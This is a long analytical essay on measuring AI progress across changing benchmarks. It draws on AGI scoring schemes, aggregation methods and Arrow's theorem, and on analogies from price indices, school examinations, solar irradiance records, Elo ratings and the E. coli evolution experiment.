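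| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

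The cap on each domain's score limits how much strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so becoming a better mathematician than any human would add nothing to its total. But a system can reach 90% with no ability in one domain.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory doesn't supply the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* separates the theory's independent origin from later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. Some of those choices look odd. For example, planning is worth 1 point, the same as pointer fluency. One sample task for pointer fluency is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal weights to emphasise breadth.

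They also warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain as well. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott go further in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), writing that a full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Taken literally, this would make the overall score equal to the lowest domain score, which is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Yet the same article describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, which makes sense only if points in different domains can be added together.

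Developers already use models' strengths to compensate for their weaknesses, so how well this works is partly an empirical question. For example, a model that can't store new memories can keep a long record of its work in its context window, the text it can consider at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one requires a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If better workarounds let systems do such tasks reliably, a score of zero for memory storage would matter less to people interested in useful work, though it would still matter to those measuring similarity to human abilities.

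### Averaging over several kinds of mean

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. People's reasoning depends on working memory, for example, and their learning depends on long-term memory. Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati calculates the generalised mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

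coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

A system with equal scores in all domains keeps that score, so B gets 60. A gets about 43. Applied to the ten-domain results, the measure gives GPT-4 about 7% and GPT-5 about 24%. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the total in the table.)

The result for GPT-5 depends heavily on its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and for negative exponents the formula would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with 0.0001%, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% and a coherence score of 24%. A floor of 1% would raise the geometric mean to 39% and the coherence score to about 36%. Few tests could distinguish an ability of 0.0001% from one of 1%, so the coherence score of 24% is much less precise than it looks.

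Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, only three points higher, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. That increase is reasonable if poor memory was limiting all of GPT-5's other abilities. If it wasn't, the coherence score would rise sharply even though users noticed only a modest improvement.

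As supporting evidence, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on a difficult reasoning test. This support is weak because a model's score on a test depends on how hard its designers made it, and an easier test would have matched the arithmetic mean just as well.

Difficulty causes a bigger problem when Fourati applies the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro gets a coherence score of 67%. GPT-5.1 scored 1% on one of them, a collection of very hard mathematics contest problems. Its harmonic mean is about 11% over all 17 benchmarks and 28% without that test. But GPT-5.1 also scored 94% on another mathematics competition, so it clearly doesn't lack mathematical ability. A low score shows a missing ability only if a generally capable system should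 pass the test.

A geometric mean is zero if any domain score is zero, which is a serious problem when harder tests keep replacing old ones. Four of the five systems tested on FrontierMath Erdős scored zero, so adding that benchmark as its own domain would reduce their overall scores to zero. Measures that penalise weak domains therefore need scores set against a stable standard, such as what an educated adult can do. The ten-domain score is an attempt to do this.

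Neither scheme seems to have produced scores for a 2026 system. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used the original scores. That month, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions.

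The definition is a list of task descriptions, and people have to grade each new model against them before it has a score. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Checking those forecasts will require people to grade later models.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

A designer who doubts that scores from different domains are comparable might use only how systems rank on each test. The original leaderboard of HELM, a Stanford University evaluation project, used a common method of this kind called the mean win rate. It calculates the share of other systems that a system beats on each test, then averages those shares across tests.

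When only A and B are compared, A wins two of the three domains, so its mean win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. Adding two systems that are worse than B in every domain, one scoring 50, 50 and 30 and the other 50, 50 and 40, reverses the ranking. A still beats every system in the first two domains and none in the third, so its mean win rate stays at 67%. B now beats two of its three rivals in each of the first two domains and all three in the third, so its mean win rate rises to 78%. A company could therefore move B ahead of A by submitting two inferior models.

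The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings fully avoids this kind of problem. His theorem is about elections, but it also applies to tests ranking systems instead of voters ranking candidates. Suppose a rule has to turn any possible set of test rankings of at least three systems into one consistent overall ranking. If every test ranks one system above another, the overall ranking must do the same. The order of any two systems must also depend only on how the tests rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rules that meet these conditions copy the ranking of a single test and ignore the others.

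Mean win rate fails because the order of two systems depends on which other systems are included. Majority voting between each pair of systems avoids that fault but can produce a cycle. If three tests rank three systems X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then X beats Y on two tests, Y beats Z on two and Z beats X on two, so no system comes first. Cycles can't occur if the tests' rankings are similar enough in certain ways, but a designer can't be sure in advance that the next set of tests will meet that condition. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for ways around Arrow's impossibility theorem in benchmarking with several criteria.

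Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a progress score, because it covers only rules that ignore the sizes of the differences between scores. An arithmetic mean of scores on a fixed scale meets all of Arrow's conditions. The order of A and B depends only on their own scores, and no single test always determines the overall order. But the designer has to defend the assumption that a point in one domain is comparable with a point in another. A geometric mean requires a slightly weaker assumption, since doubling every score on one test leaves the order of the systems unchanged. It does need a meaningful zero, which is why the correction for guessing could reverse the order of A and B.

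Even averages of scores become less stable when the tests disagree. In *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They found that the more a benchmark's tests disagreed about the order of the models, the more the overall order shifted after changes that should not matter, such as adding weaker models or rescaling a test without altering its own ranking.

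A third system that scores 70 in every domain would beat B under any weights and any of the means in the table, because it scores higher than B on every test. A scores higher than B on some tests and lower on others, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the weights and the mean. Such mixed results would be rare if a single general factor made systems improve in all domains together. But a designer who wants to measure generality has a good reason to include tests that rank systems differently, since tests that all gave the same ranking would not have revealed A's weakness in the third domain.

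## Carrying a score across a change of tests: lessons from price indices and school examinations

A weighted average of test results can measure progress only while its tests stay in use. When a harder test replaces one of them, evaluators have to put the old and new results on one scale, a step statisticians call linking. Linking requires either systems that took both tests or tasks that appear in both. Government statisticians have the same problem when shops stop selling goods in a price index, and examiners have it whenever they write new questions.

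### Linking A, B and C

In the earlier example, A and B scored 80% and 90% on the old test, and B and C scored 30% and 50% on its harder replacement. To convert C's 50% to the old scale, the evaluator has to assume that some measure of the gap between B and C stays the same when the test changes.

The evaluator could assume that the ratio of C's score to B's is the same on both tests. C solved 1.67 times as many of the new tasks as B, so B's 90% on the old test would give C 150%. Assuming the same 20-point difference instead would give C 110%, and both scores are impossible. The evaluator could also assume that the ratio of their failures is the same. C failed 50 new tasks for every 70 that B failed, so it would fail 7.1% of the old tasks and score 92.9%.

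Statisticians often prefer to keep the ratio of the odds constant, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the new test, C's odds are 1 and B's are 0.43, so C's are 2.33 times as high. B's odds on the old test are 9, so C's would be 21 (9 × 2.33), which is equivalent to a score of 95.5%. This is a link in log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a ratio adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds.

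| What stays constant | C on the old test | From A to B | From B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of scores | 150% | score up 12.5% | score up 67% |
| Difference in scores | 110% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of odds | 95.5% | odds × 2.25 | odds × 2.33 |
| Ratio of failures | 92.9% | failures down 50% | failures down 29% |

Every row uses the same test results, but C's gain over B looks much larger than B's gain over A in the top two rows, about equal in the third and smaller in the last.

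A link in log-odds never produces a score above 100%, and it gives the same answer whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. But the ratio of two systems' odds may change from test to test, which the evaluator could check by giving A the new test as well. A should score 16% if the ratio of odds is constant, 20% if the difference in scores is constant, and 27% if the ratio of scores is constant. A constant ratio of failures would mean that A fails 140% of the tasks, so the evaluator can reject that rule without running the test. With only 50 questions, chance would move A's score by five or six points, so the evaluator would need a longer test to tell 16% from 20%.

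### Baskets, chains and drift

Economists who measure inflation start with a basket of goods, much as a benchmark starts with a set of tasks. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate by a panel of economists, shows why the choice of basket matters. In its example, beef and chicken each cost $1 a pound at first, and a household buys a pound of each. Later, beef costs $1.60 a pound and chicken $0.80, and the household buys 0.8 pounds of beef and 2 pounds of chicken.

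A Laspeyres index prices the old basket at both dates. Its cost rises from $2.00 to $2.40, or 20%, which is too high because the household has switched to the cheaper meat. A Paasche index prices the new basket, which would have cost $2.80 at the old prices and now costs $2.88, a rise of 3%, which is too low. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two and gives 11%. People also change what they ask of AI systems as the systems improve, so progress on the tasks users brought in 2023 can differ from progress on those they bring in 2026.

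Baskets also go out of date. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, examined eight years of household purchases covering more than 290,000 products. By the last month, only 32% of spending went on products also bought in the first month. Statisticians get around this by chaining, which means comparing each month with the next, using products on sale in both, and multiplying the resulting price ratios. If prices rise by 2% one month and 3% the next, the chained index rises by 5.06%. A progress score that links each test to its successor is also chained.

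Chained indices can drift. Imagine that coffee and tea each cost $1 and each take half of a household's spending. Coffee goes on sale at half price and the household stocks up, so coffee takes 75% of that month's spending. The next month coffee costs $1 again, but the cupboard is full and coffee takes only 20%. A Törnqvist index weights each price change by the product's average share of spending in the two months, so the fall in the coffee price gets a weight of 62.5% and the rise gets 47.5%. The chained index ends at 0.90 instead of 1, although both prices are back where they started.

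In Fox and colleagues' data, a chained Törnqvist index showed prices falling by 16% over the eight years. An index that compares every month with every other month, and so cannot drift, showed them rising by 2.5%. However, each new month of data changes that index's past figures. Statistical agencies can avoid these revisions by calculating the index over a moving window of months and splicing the windows together, but Fox and colleagues found that splicing brings some of the drift back. The drift was worst in categories where products came and went most often, which is a bad sign for AI benchmarks because they are also replaced often.

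The time between links also affects a chained index. *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* compared chained indices for 19 kinds of supermarket product, using weekly, monthly and quarterly data. Even with a formula of the Fisher and Törnqvist type, the choice of interval shifted the estimated price change by between 0.28% and 29.73%.

### Better goods and new goods

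When a better television replaces an old one, statisticians have to separate the change in price from the change in quality. If both models are on sale at once, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics can use the price gap between them as the value of the improvement. If the old model sells for $400 and the new one for $500, the extra $100 counts as quality and the index doesn't change. But if most buyers then switch to the new model, they evidently think the improvement is worth more than $100, and the index leaves out that additional value. The bureau can also estimate what the extra features cost to make, or use hedonic regression, which uses the prices of many models to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature.

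Entirely new goods are harder for a price index to handle. Room air conditioners were widely sold in the United States by 1951, but the consumer price index did not include them until 1964. The price of video recorders fell from about $1,000 in the late 1970s to $200 by the mid-1980s, but the index did not include them until 1987, so it missed the whole fall. A progress score would have the same fault if its designers added a skill only after systems had become good at it.

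The Boskin Commission added up these and other errors and estimated that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. An error of that size grows to about 12% in ten years. The commission calculated that the error would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006, because pensions and tax brackets rose with the index.

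The commission also describes a badly handled change of method. In 1985 the bureau changed how it measured homeowners' costs in the index used for Social Security pensions. It replaced house prices and mortgage rates with a better measure, the rent that a similar home would fetch, but it did not recalculate earlier years. The old error therefore stayed in the index, which remained 4.7% above a consistently calculated version. The Treasury estimated that by 1996 the resulting overpayments, with interest, had added $271 billion to the federal debt.

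Chaining also causes a problem for goods that improve quickly. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2024), in *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, point out that each link holds quality constant at a level typical of its own two periods. Because the next link uses a higher level, the chain as a whole doesn't compare prices at a single level of quality, and some of the improvement gets counted as a price change. For televisions and computers, the chained indices fell faster than an index that gives each product one fixed quality value throughout. The differences were small for calculators and dot matrix printers, which were hardly improving.

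A chain of AI tests measures early progress on easy tasks and later progress on hard ones, so its total over ten years is not the gain on any particular set of tasks, even if every link is accurate.

### Two centuries of computing on one scale

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) built a series much like the one AI researchers want. It measures the computing power of 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, relative to that of a person working by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has a computing power of 1.

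No single test suited all the machines. Nordhaus compared the earliest ones by how fast they could add, since most could do little else. For machines from the 1940s to the 1970s, he used formulas that combined calculating speed with memory and other features. For later ones, he used benchmarks of whole programs, such as a chess game and a fluid simulation. In the linked series, computing power grows by a factor of about two trillion between 1850 and 2006.

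To check the linked series for drift, Nordhaus had a modern computer do the original task. It performed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and from the times he calculated that it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand. The linked series put the same machine at 410 billion, a difference of about 15%, which is small for such a long chain. The check covers only arithmetic, though, and it isn't fully independent, because Nordhaus converted the times into computing power with one of the formulas used in the series. It also worked because speed has no upper limit. A 2026 model would score close to 100% on a test from 2020, so the score wouldn't show the full extent of its improvement.

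Nordhaus's comparisons of modern benchmarks are less reassuring. Two popular tests of personal computers, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, ranked 30 machines similarly, with a correlation of 0.962. Yet performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on SYSmark98 and 24% on WorldBench. Neither rate is precise, because the data covered only eleven months and each rate had a standard error of about 20 percentage points. But the machines were identical, and the tests' publishers could not explain the gap.

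From 1992 to 2002, WorldBench results grew by 52% a year and Nordhaus's series by 62%, again per dollar. Both rates are continuously compounded, so after ten years the totals differ by a factor of 2.7. Two AI benchmarks could likewise rank models almost identically and still give very different rates of progress.

### How examiners reuse questions

Students take an examination once, so examiners usually link tests through shared questions instead of shared test takers. Suppose last year's students answered 50% of a set of questions correctly, and this year's students answer 60% of those same questions and 40% of a new set. On the shared questions, the odds of a correct answer have risen from 1 to 1.5, so this year's students are better. Their odds on the new questions are only 0.67, so the new questions are harder by a factor of 2.25. Last year's students would have had odds of 0.44 on them,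 or a score of about 31%. Without the shared questions, the drop from 50% to 40% would have made this year's students look worse.

The OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices* describes a more elaborate version used in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. For the 2022 round, the OECD kept 74 of the 234 mathematics questions from earlier rounds. It already had estimates of each one's difficulty and slope (how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability). It first held those values fixed and estimated the new questions' values on the same scale. It then checked whether the old questions still behaved as before, and re-estimated the values of some that did not. Students' scores came from their answers to old and new questions together.

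This procedure carries forward a unit that the OECD set by convention. The first time each subject was PISA's main focus, the OECD set the average for students in OECD countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, and it has not reset the scale since. *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives an average of 463 in mathematics, which readers can compare with the 500 of 2003, although the OECD now has more members.

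If the reused questions have changed in relative difficulty, comparisons over time become less certain. The OECD expresses this uncertainty in score points as a link error. If the averages in two rounds each have a standard error of 2 points and the link error is 3, the change between them has a standard error of √(2² + 2² + 3²), or 4.1 points. Testing more students reduces the standard errors of the averages but not the link error. Similarly, running an AI benchmark many times reduces the random error in each score but not the error from linking different versions of the test.

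### Growth across school years

An eight-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully take the same mathematics test. To put their scores on one scale, examiners use shared questions to link the tests for neighbouring school years, then combine these links across the years. This method is called vertical scaling. AI systems released several years apart need a similar method, because a test that suits one is far too easy or too hard for the other.

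Shared questions can show that pupils improve each year without showing whether they improve by equal amounts. If a typical pupil's odds of answering each question in a fixed set correctly double every year, the shape of the growth depends on the scale used.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50 | 67 | 80 | 89 | shrinks |
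| Log-odds | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | constant |
| Odds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | expands |

All three rows describe the same answers, so no further testing of these pupils could show which scale is right. American test publishers met this problem in the 1980s. An older scaling method tended to show the gaps between pupils' abilities widening as they moved up through school, while methods based on item response theory, which estimates ability and question difficulty together, tended to show the gaps narrowing. *A New Approach to Avoiding Problems of Scale in Interpreting Trends* (1988) warned that drawing policy conclusions from national surveys is treacherous when the data do not determine a unique scale. The same objection can be made to claims that AI progress is accelerating.

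### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to track how standards change. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that between 1984 and 1986 reading results dropped sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. Nobody could think of a reason why reading would fall so far in two years at ages 9 and 17 but not at 13. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the investigation delayed publication by at least four months, and that these were apparently the first such abnormal results in the assessment's 18-year history.

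The 1986 test had reused questions from 1984 in a different order and alongside different material. To find out whether this mattered, the investigators gave the 1984 and 1986 versions to equally able groups of students in 1988, so any difference in scores had to come from the form of the test. Zwick (1992) attributes the apparent drop partly to the changes in order and context. Education Week (1990) reported that the final analysis, by Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, found only a slight decline at all three ages in 1986, followed by a recovery in 1988. NAEP officials still declined to publish the original 1986 results.

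Beaton and Zwick drew a rule from this: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended counting new questions toward long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

AI evaluators regularly break this rule, for example when they change the token budget for FrontierMath or the harness for ARC-AGI-3. They can correct for such changes more easily than NAEP could. NAEP could not retest the 17-year-olds of 1984 at the same age, but AI evaluators can run last year's model again under both sets of conditions if they still have access to it.

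Following the rule strictly means keeping an unchanged test that gradually stops matching what schools teach. The United States has dealt with this by keeping an old trend test, with results going back to the early 1970s, alongside a main test that changes with the curriculum. The two tests use separate scales, and the National Assessment Governing Board acknowledges that their trend lines do not quite match where they cover the same years. PISA's organisers face the same problem. When they released some of the old reading questions to the public before the 2022 round, they regrouped the rest with as few changes as possible, according to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023).

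An assessment is also of little use if people dismiss every surprising result as a fault in the test. Education Week (1988) quoted this complaint while a panel was reviewing NAEP. In 2022, average PISA mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by almost 15 points, although no previous change between rounds had exceeded four. The OECD published the fall along with checks on how seriously students had taken the test. The pandemic could also plausibly explain a real decline, whereas NAEP had no such explanation in 1986.

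### A gap in the solar record

Satellites have measured the Sun's total output since 1978, but no single instrument has lasted the whole time. The instruments' absolute readings differ by several watts per square metre, far more than any trend researchers are looking for, so a continuous record depends on periods when two instruments were working at once. Two of the best, ACRIM-1 and ACRIM-2, never overlapped. ERB and ERBE operated during the gap between them, which began in 1989 and lasted about two years, but their readings drifted apart.

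The ACRIM team trusts ERB and thinks ERBE deteriorated. Researchers at the Davos observatory think ERB became more sensitive, and their own account, PMOD/WRC's *Solar Constant*, lists a correction for the gap among the main adjustments to their record. The ACRIM record shows the Sun growing brighter between the quiet points of its cycle in 1986 and 1996, but the Davos record doesn't. The two methods differ by up to 0.7 watts per square metre across the gap, about one part in 2,000 of the Sun's output, which is enough to determine whether there is a trend.

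Researchers have tried to settle the dispute with other evidence, such as the magnetic activity visible on the Sun's surface, but the dispute then became partly about which model to use. *ACRIM-gap and total solar irradiance revisited* objects that the ACRIM team bridged the gap with a model designed for long-term reconstructions, and instead uses a version that is more accurate over months and years. *A Bayesian model for inferring total solar irradiance from proxies* combines the satellite readings with several indirect indicators and estimates the drift of each instrument. It puts the change across the gap at 0.01 watts per square metre, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.09, which is strong evidence against the ACRIM trend. However, if ERB had been the only instrument working during the gap, researchers would have had much less reason to suspect a problem.

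### Rules for linking AI tests

Evaluators should link two tests before the old one saturates, because the standard error of a score in log-odds grows as the score approaches 100%. On a 50-question test, it is 0.28 at a score of 50%, 0.47 at 90% and about 1 at 98%. In the latest FrontierMath results, only GPT-6 Astra scored above zero on FrontierMath Erdős. It solved just two of those problems and had missed just one in Tier 4. A link between the two tests through Astra alone would have a standard error of about 1.2 in log-odds, so its 95% interval would run from roughly one-eleventh of the estimated odds to eleven times them, which is too wide to be useful. A test of intermediate difficulty, on which several systems score between perhaps 20% and 80%, would link them much better.

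The overlap should also include many different systems. If individual strengths and weaknesses typically move a system's result by 0.5 in log-odds between two tests, linking the tests through one system gives an error of 0.5 from this source alone. Nine unrelated systems reduce the error to about 0.17. Nine models from one developer would help much less, because they have similar training and probably similar weaknesses. Using several systems also lets the evaluator check the linking rule, as testing A on the new test would have done.

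Tasks shared by the old and new tests make good anchors, provided that they stay secret and that the harness, budget and scoring don't change. If they leak into training data, newer systems will do better on them because of the leak, and linking the tests will then inflate those systems' progress on every new task. Examiners often aim to carry over at least a fifth of a test, and PISA mathematics carried over nearly a third. Models with downloadable weights are also useful anchors, since evaluators can run exactly the same system years later.

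An anchor from outside the series can reveal problems that the shared tasks miss. In American schools, gains on high-stakes state tests tended not to show up on NAEP, according to *One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards Over Time*. An AI score needs a similar check against a test that developers have little reason to train for.

Benchmarks wear out fast enough that a ten-year series may need three to ten links. Independent random errors partly cancel out. If each link has a standard error of 0.3 in log-odds, the total standard error is 0.6 after four links and 0.9 after nine. Errors in a consistent direction add up, so a bias of 0.1 per link also reaches 0.9 after nine links. Such a bias is quite likely because developers tune their models to the test in use, so the bridging systems may do worse on its replacement than their general ability would warrant. Newer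 systems then look further ahead than they are, and every link exaggerates progress.

Linking each test to several earlier ones, instead of only to its immediate predecessor, limits the damage from one bad link. Evaluators can then re-estimate the whole scale whenever new results arrive, but doing so changes figures that people have already quoted. To handle the same problem for inflation, the Boskin Commission sensibly proposed a prompt monthly index for everyday use and a separate annual one whose full history statisticians would revise as they learned more.

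## Measuring progress when opponents and environments change too

Linking two tests requires something that stays the same in both, such as a shared question or a system that took both. In a competitive game, the test is the opponent, and opponents improve. A chess player who wins half of their games every year for ten years may have become much stronger or not changed at all. AI developers face the same difficulty when they train systems against each other, when software generates new tasks during training, and when users judge models by comparing them.

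### How Elo ratings work

Chess federations use a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed in the 1960s. The difference between two players' ratings gives a forecast of the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has a rating of 1700 and B has 1500, the exponent is −0.5 and A's chance of winning is 1/1.316, or 76%. After the game, each rating changes by K × (result − forecast), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K is typically 16 or 32. With K at 32, A gains 8 points if it wins and drops 24 if it loses, and B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

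Elo's method adjusts ratings after each game. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula but finds the ratings that make a whole set of results most probable. This suits players whose strength doesn't change, such as a fixed version of an AI model.

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so these ratings are log-odds in different units and rest on the same assumption as a link in log-odds. Under that assumption, if A's odds against B are 3 to 1, and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 9 to 1, a 90% chance. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are transitive, meaning that a better player is favoured against a worse one, but that strengths don't add up this way. If A beats C only 80% of the time, Elo ratings can still rank the three players correctly, but the gaps between them will be wrong. That matters for a progress score because people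 read the gaps as amounts of progress.

### How a whole pool can drift

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the forecasts unchanged. For the same reason, if every player improves equally, nobody's rating changes.

Players' ratings can also change when their play hasn't, because other players bring points into the pool and take them out. If a newcomer starts at 1500, improves, wins 200 points from established players and retires at 1700, the remaining players have lost 200 points between them without playing any worse. If the newcomer instead loses 200 points and quits, the others keep those points and their ratings rise.

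A chess program can serve as an anchor because the same version, with the same settings and hardware, plays equally well whenever someone runs it. The keepers of a rating list can fix the program's rating permanently and calculate other ratings from games against it. They can rate other programs and living players this way. Bobby Fischer, the 1972 world champion, is dead and can't play against an anchor, but records of his moves survive.

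In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used such records to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. From three periods, they collected games between players whose ratings were both close to the same round number, such as 2500. They skipped the opening moves and any position in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. In each remaining position, the program Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 possible moves. Regan and Haworth then fitted a model in which players choose a move less often the further it falls short of the best one. The model's main parameter, sensitivity, describes how small a difference between moves a player can detect, and a lower value means a better player.

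| Elo rating | Sensitivity, 1976–79 | Sensitivity, 1991–94 | Sensitivity, 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| 2500 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 2400 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 2300 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.111 |

Players with the same rating chose moves of about the same quality in all three periods, so Regan and Haworth concluded that ratings had inflated little or not at all. Only Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2700 in the 1970s, while thirty or more players usually did in the 2000s. If a given rating reflected the same skill in both decades, those later players were better than everyone in the 1970s except Fischer and Karpov.

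The result is persuasive about large drift but not about small drift, because Regan and Haworth had not yet calculated confidence intervals. Rybka 3 was also an imperfect judge. They estimated that it played at about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used, hardly better than the best players in the sample. Players in 2006 had also trained with chess programs and may have picked up the programs' preferences. That would make them look better by this method and could hide some inflation.

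AI evaluators can apply the idea by saving the complete answers of each model they test. A better judge could then grade the old answers and the new ones together, even if the old model no longer runs.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. Elo's method gives all three the same rating, so it predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match, even though every result is certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a real cycle among three programs that play the board game Go. They are Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a network that judges positions (the value version) and one with a network that suggests moves (the policy version).

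| Match | Actual result | Elo forecast | Forecast with two extra numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The Elo forecasts are wrong about the winner in two of the three matches. No ratings could correctly predict all three winners, since each program would need a higher rating than the next one around the circle. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that ratings can reproduce the results exactly only if the log-odds around every such loop add up to zero.

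They proposed two remedies. One is multidimensional Elo, which produced the forecasts in the last column. It gives each player an ordinary rating and a point (x, y) on a plane, then adds x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B to the difference in ratings. This term is positive if B's point lies anticlockwise from A's, so three players spaced evenly around a circle can each beat the next. The forecasts are much better, but a player's strength is no longer one number.

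Nash averaging, the other remedy, does produce one number. Two imaginary managers each pick a player or a mixture of players as their team, aiming for the best average log-odds of winning against the other's team. There is always some mixture that no team can beat on average. A player's score is its average log-odds of winning against that mixture.

Nash averaging keeps scores from changing when somebody enters the same system twice. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, which is 4.6 in log-odds. Each system's average is zero. If a copy of C joins the pool, the plain averages become −1.15 for A and +1.15 for B, so B looks better only because it now beats two opponents. Nash averaging splits C's weight between the two copies, so every score stays at zero.

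Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied with the best programs. They suggest that programs had seemed better than people because the benchmark contained too many games that suit programs.

Nash averaging, however, does not work as a progress score. No system can have positive average log-odds against an unbeatable mixture, so the best score is always exactly zero, even as systems improve. If a new system beats all the others, it becomes the whole mixture, and every older system's score falls even though none of them has changed. The method is better suited to comparing systems at a single date.

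*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) describes Elo as suitable only for highly transitive games. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, violate transitivity, but whether they rule out a single rating for AI progress depends on where they occur. Cycles among this year's leading systems make it hard to name a winner, but they have little effect on a comparison across several years if every new system beats every old one.

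### Bacteria and their frozen ancestors

The biologist Richard Lenski found a way to measure the progress of living things against a fixed opponent. In 1988 he started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how researchers move 1% of each population to fresh growth medium every day, where it grows about a hundredfold before the next transfer. They also freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations. The bacteria revive when thawed, so an evolved population can compete directly against its ancestor.

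For a competition, the researchers mix equal amounts of the two strains, let them grow for one cycle, and count both before and after. The traditional measure of relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates during the competition. If the evolved strain doubles seven times while the ancestor doubles five times, the evolved strain has a relative fitness of 7/5, or 1.4. The ancestor's fitness is fixed at 1 by definition.

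Fitness kept rising for 50,000 generations, though ever more slowly. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment* recounts how Wiser and colleagues compared two curves whose growth slows over time. One levels off at a maximum, while the other is a power law, which has no maximum because the logarithm of fitness rises in proportion to the logarithm of time. The power law fitted much better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the curve with a maximum underestimated the later gains.

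A fixed ancestor becomes a poor opponent once its descendants are far ahead. Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, point out that the losing strain becomes so rare by the end of a competition that researchers can't count it precisely. A benchmark on which nearly every system scores 98% has a similar problem. As one alternative, they used an opponent of intermediate fitness from an early generation, which narrows the gap. In their tests, this did not make the measurements more precise overall, so adding an intermediate opponent doesn't necessarily help.

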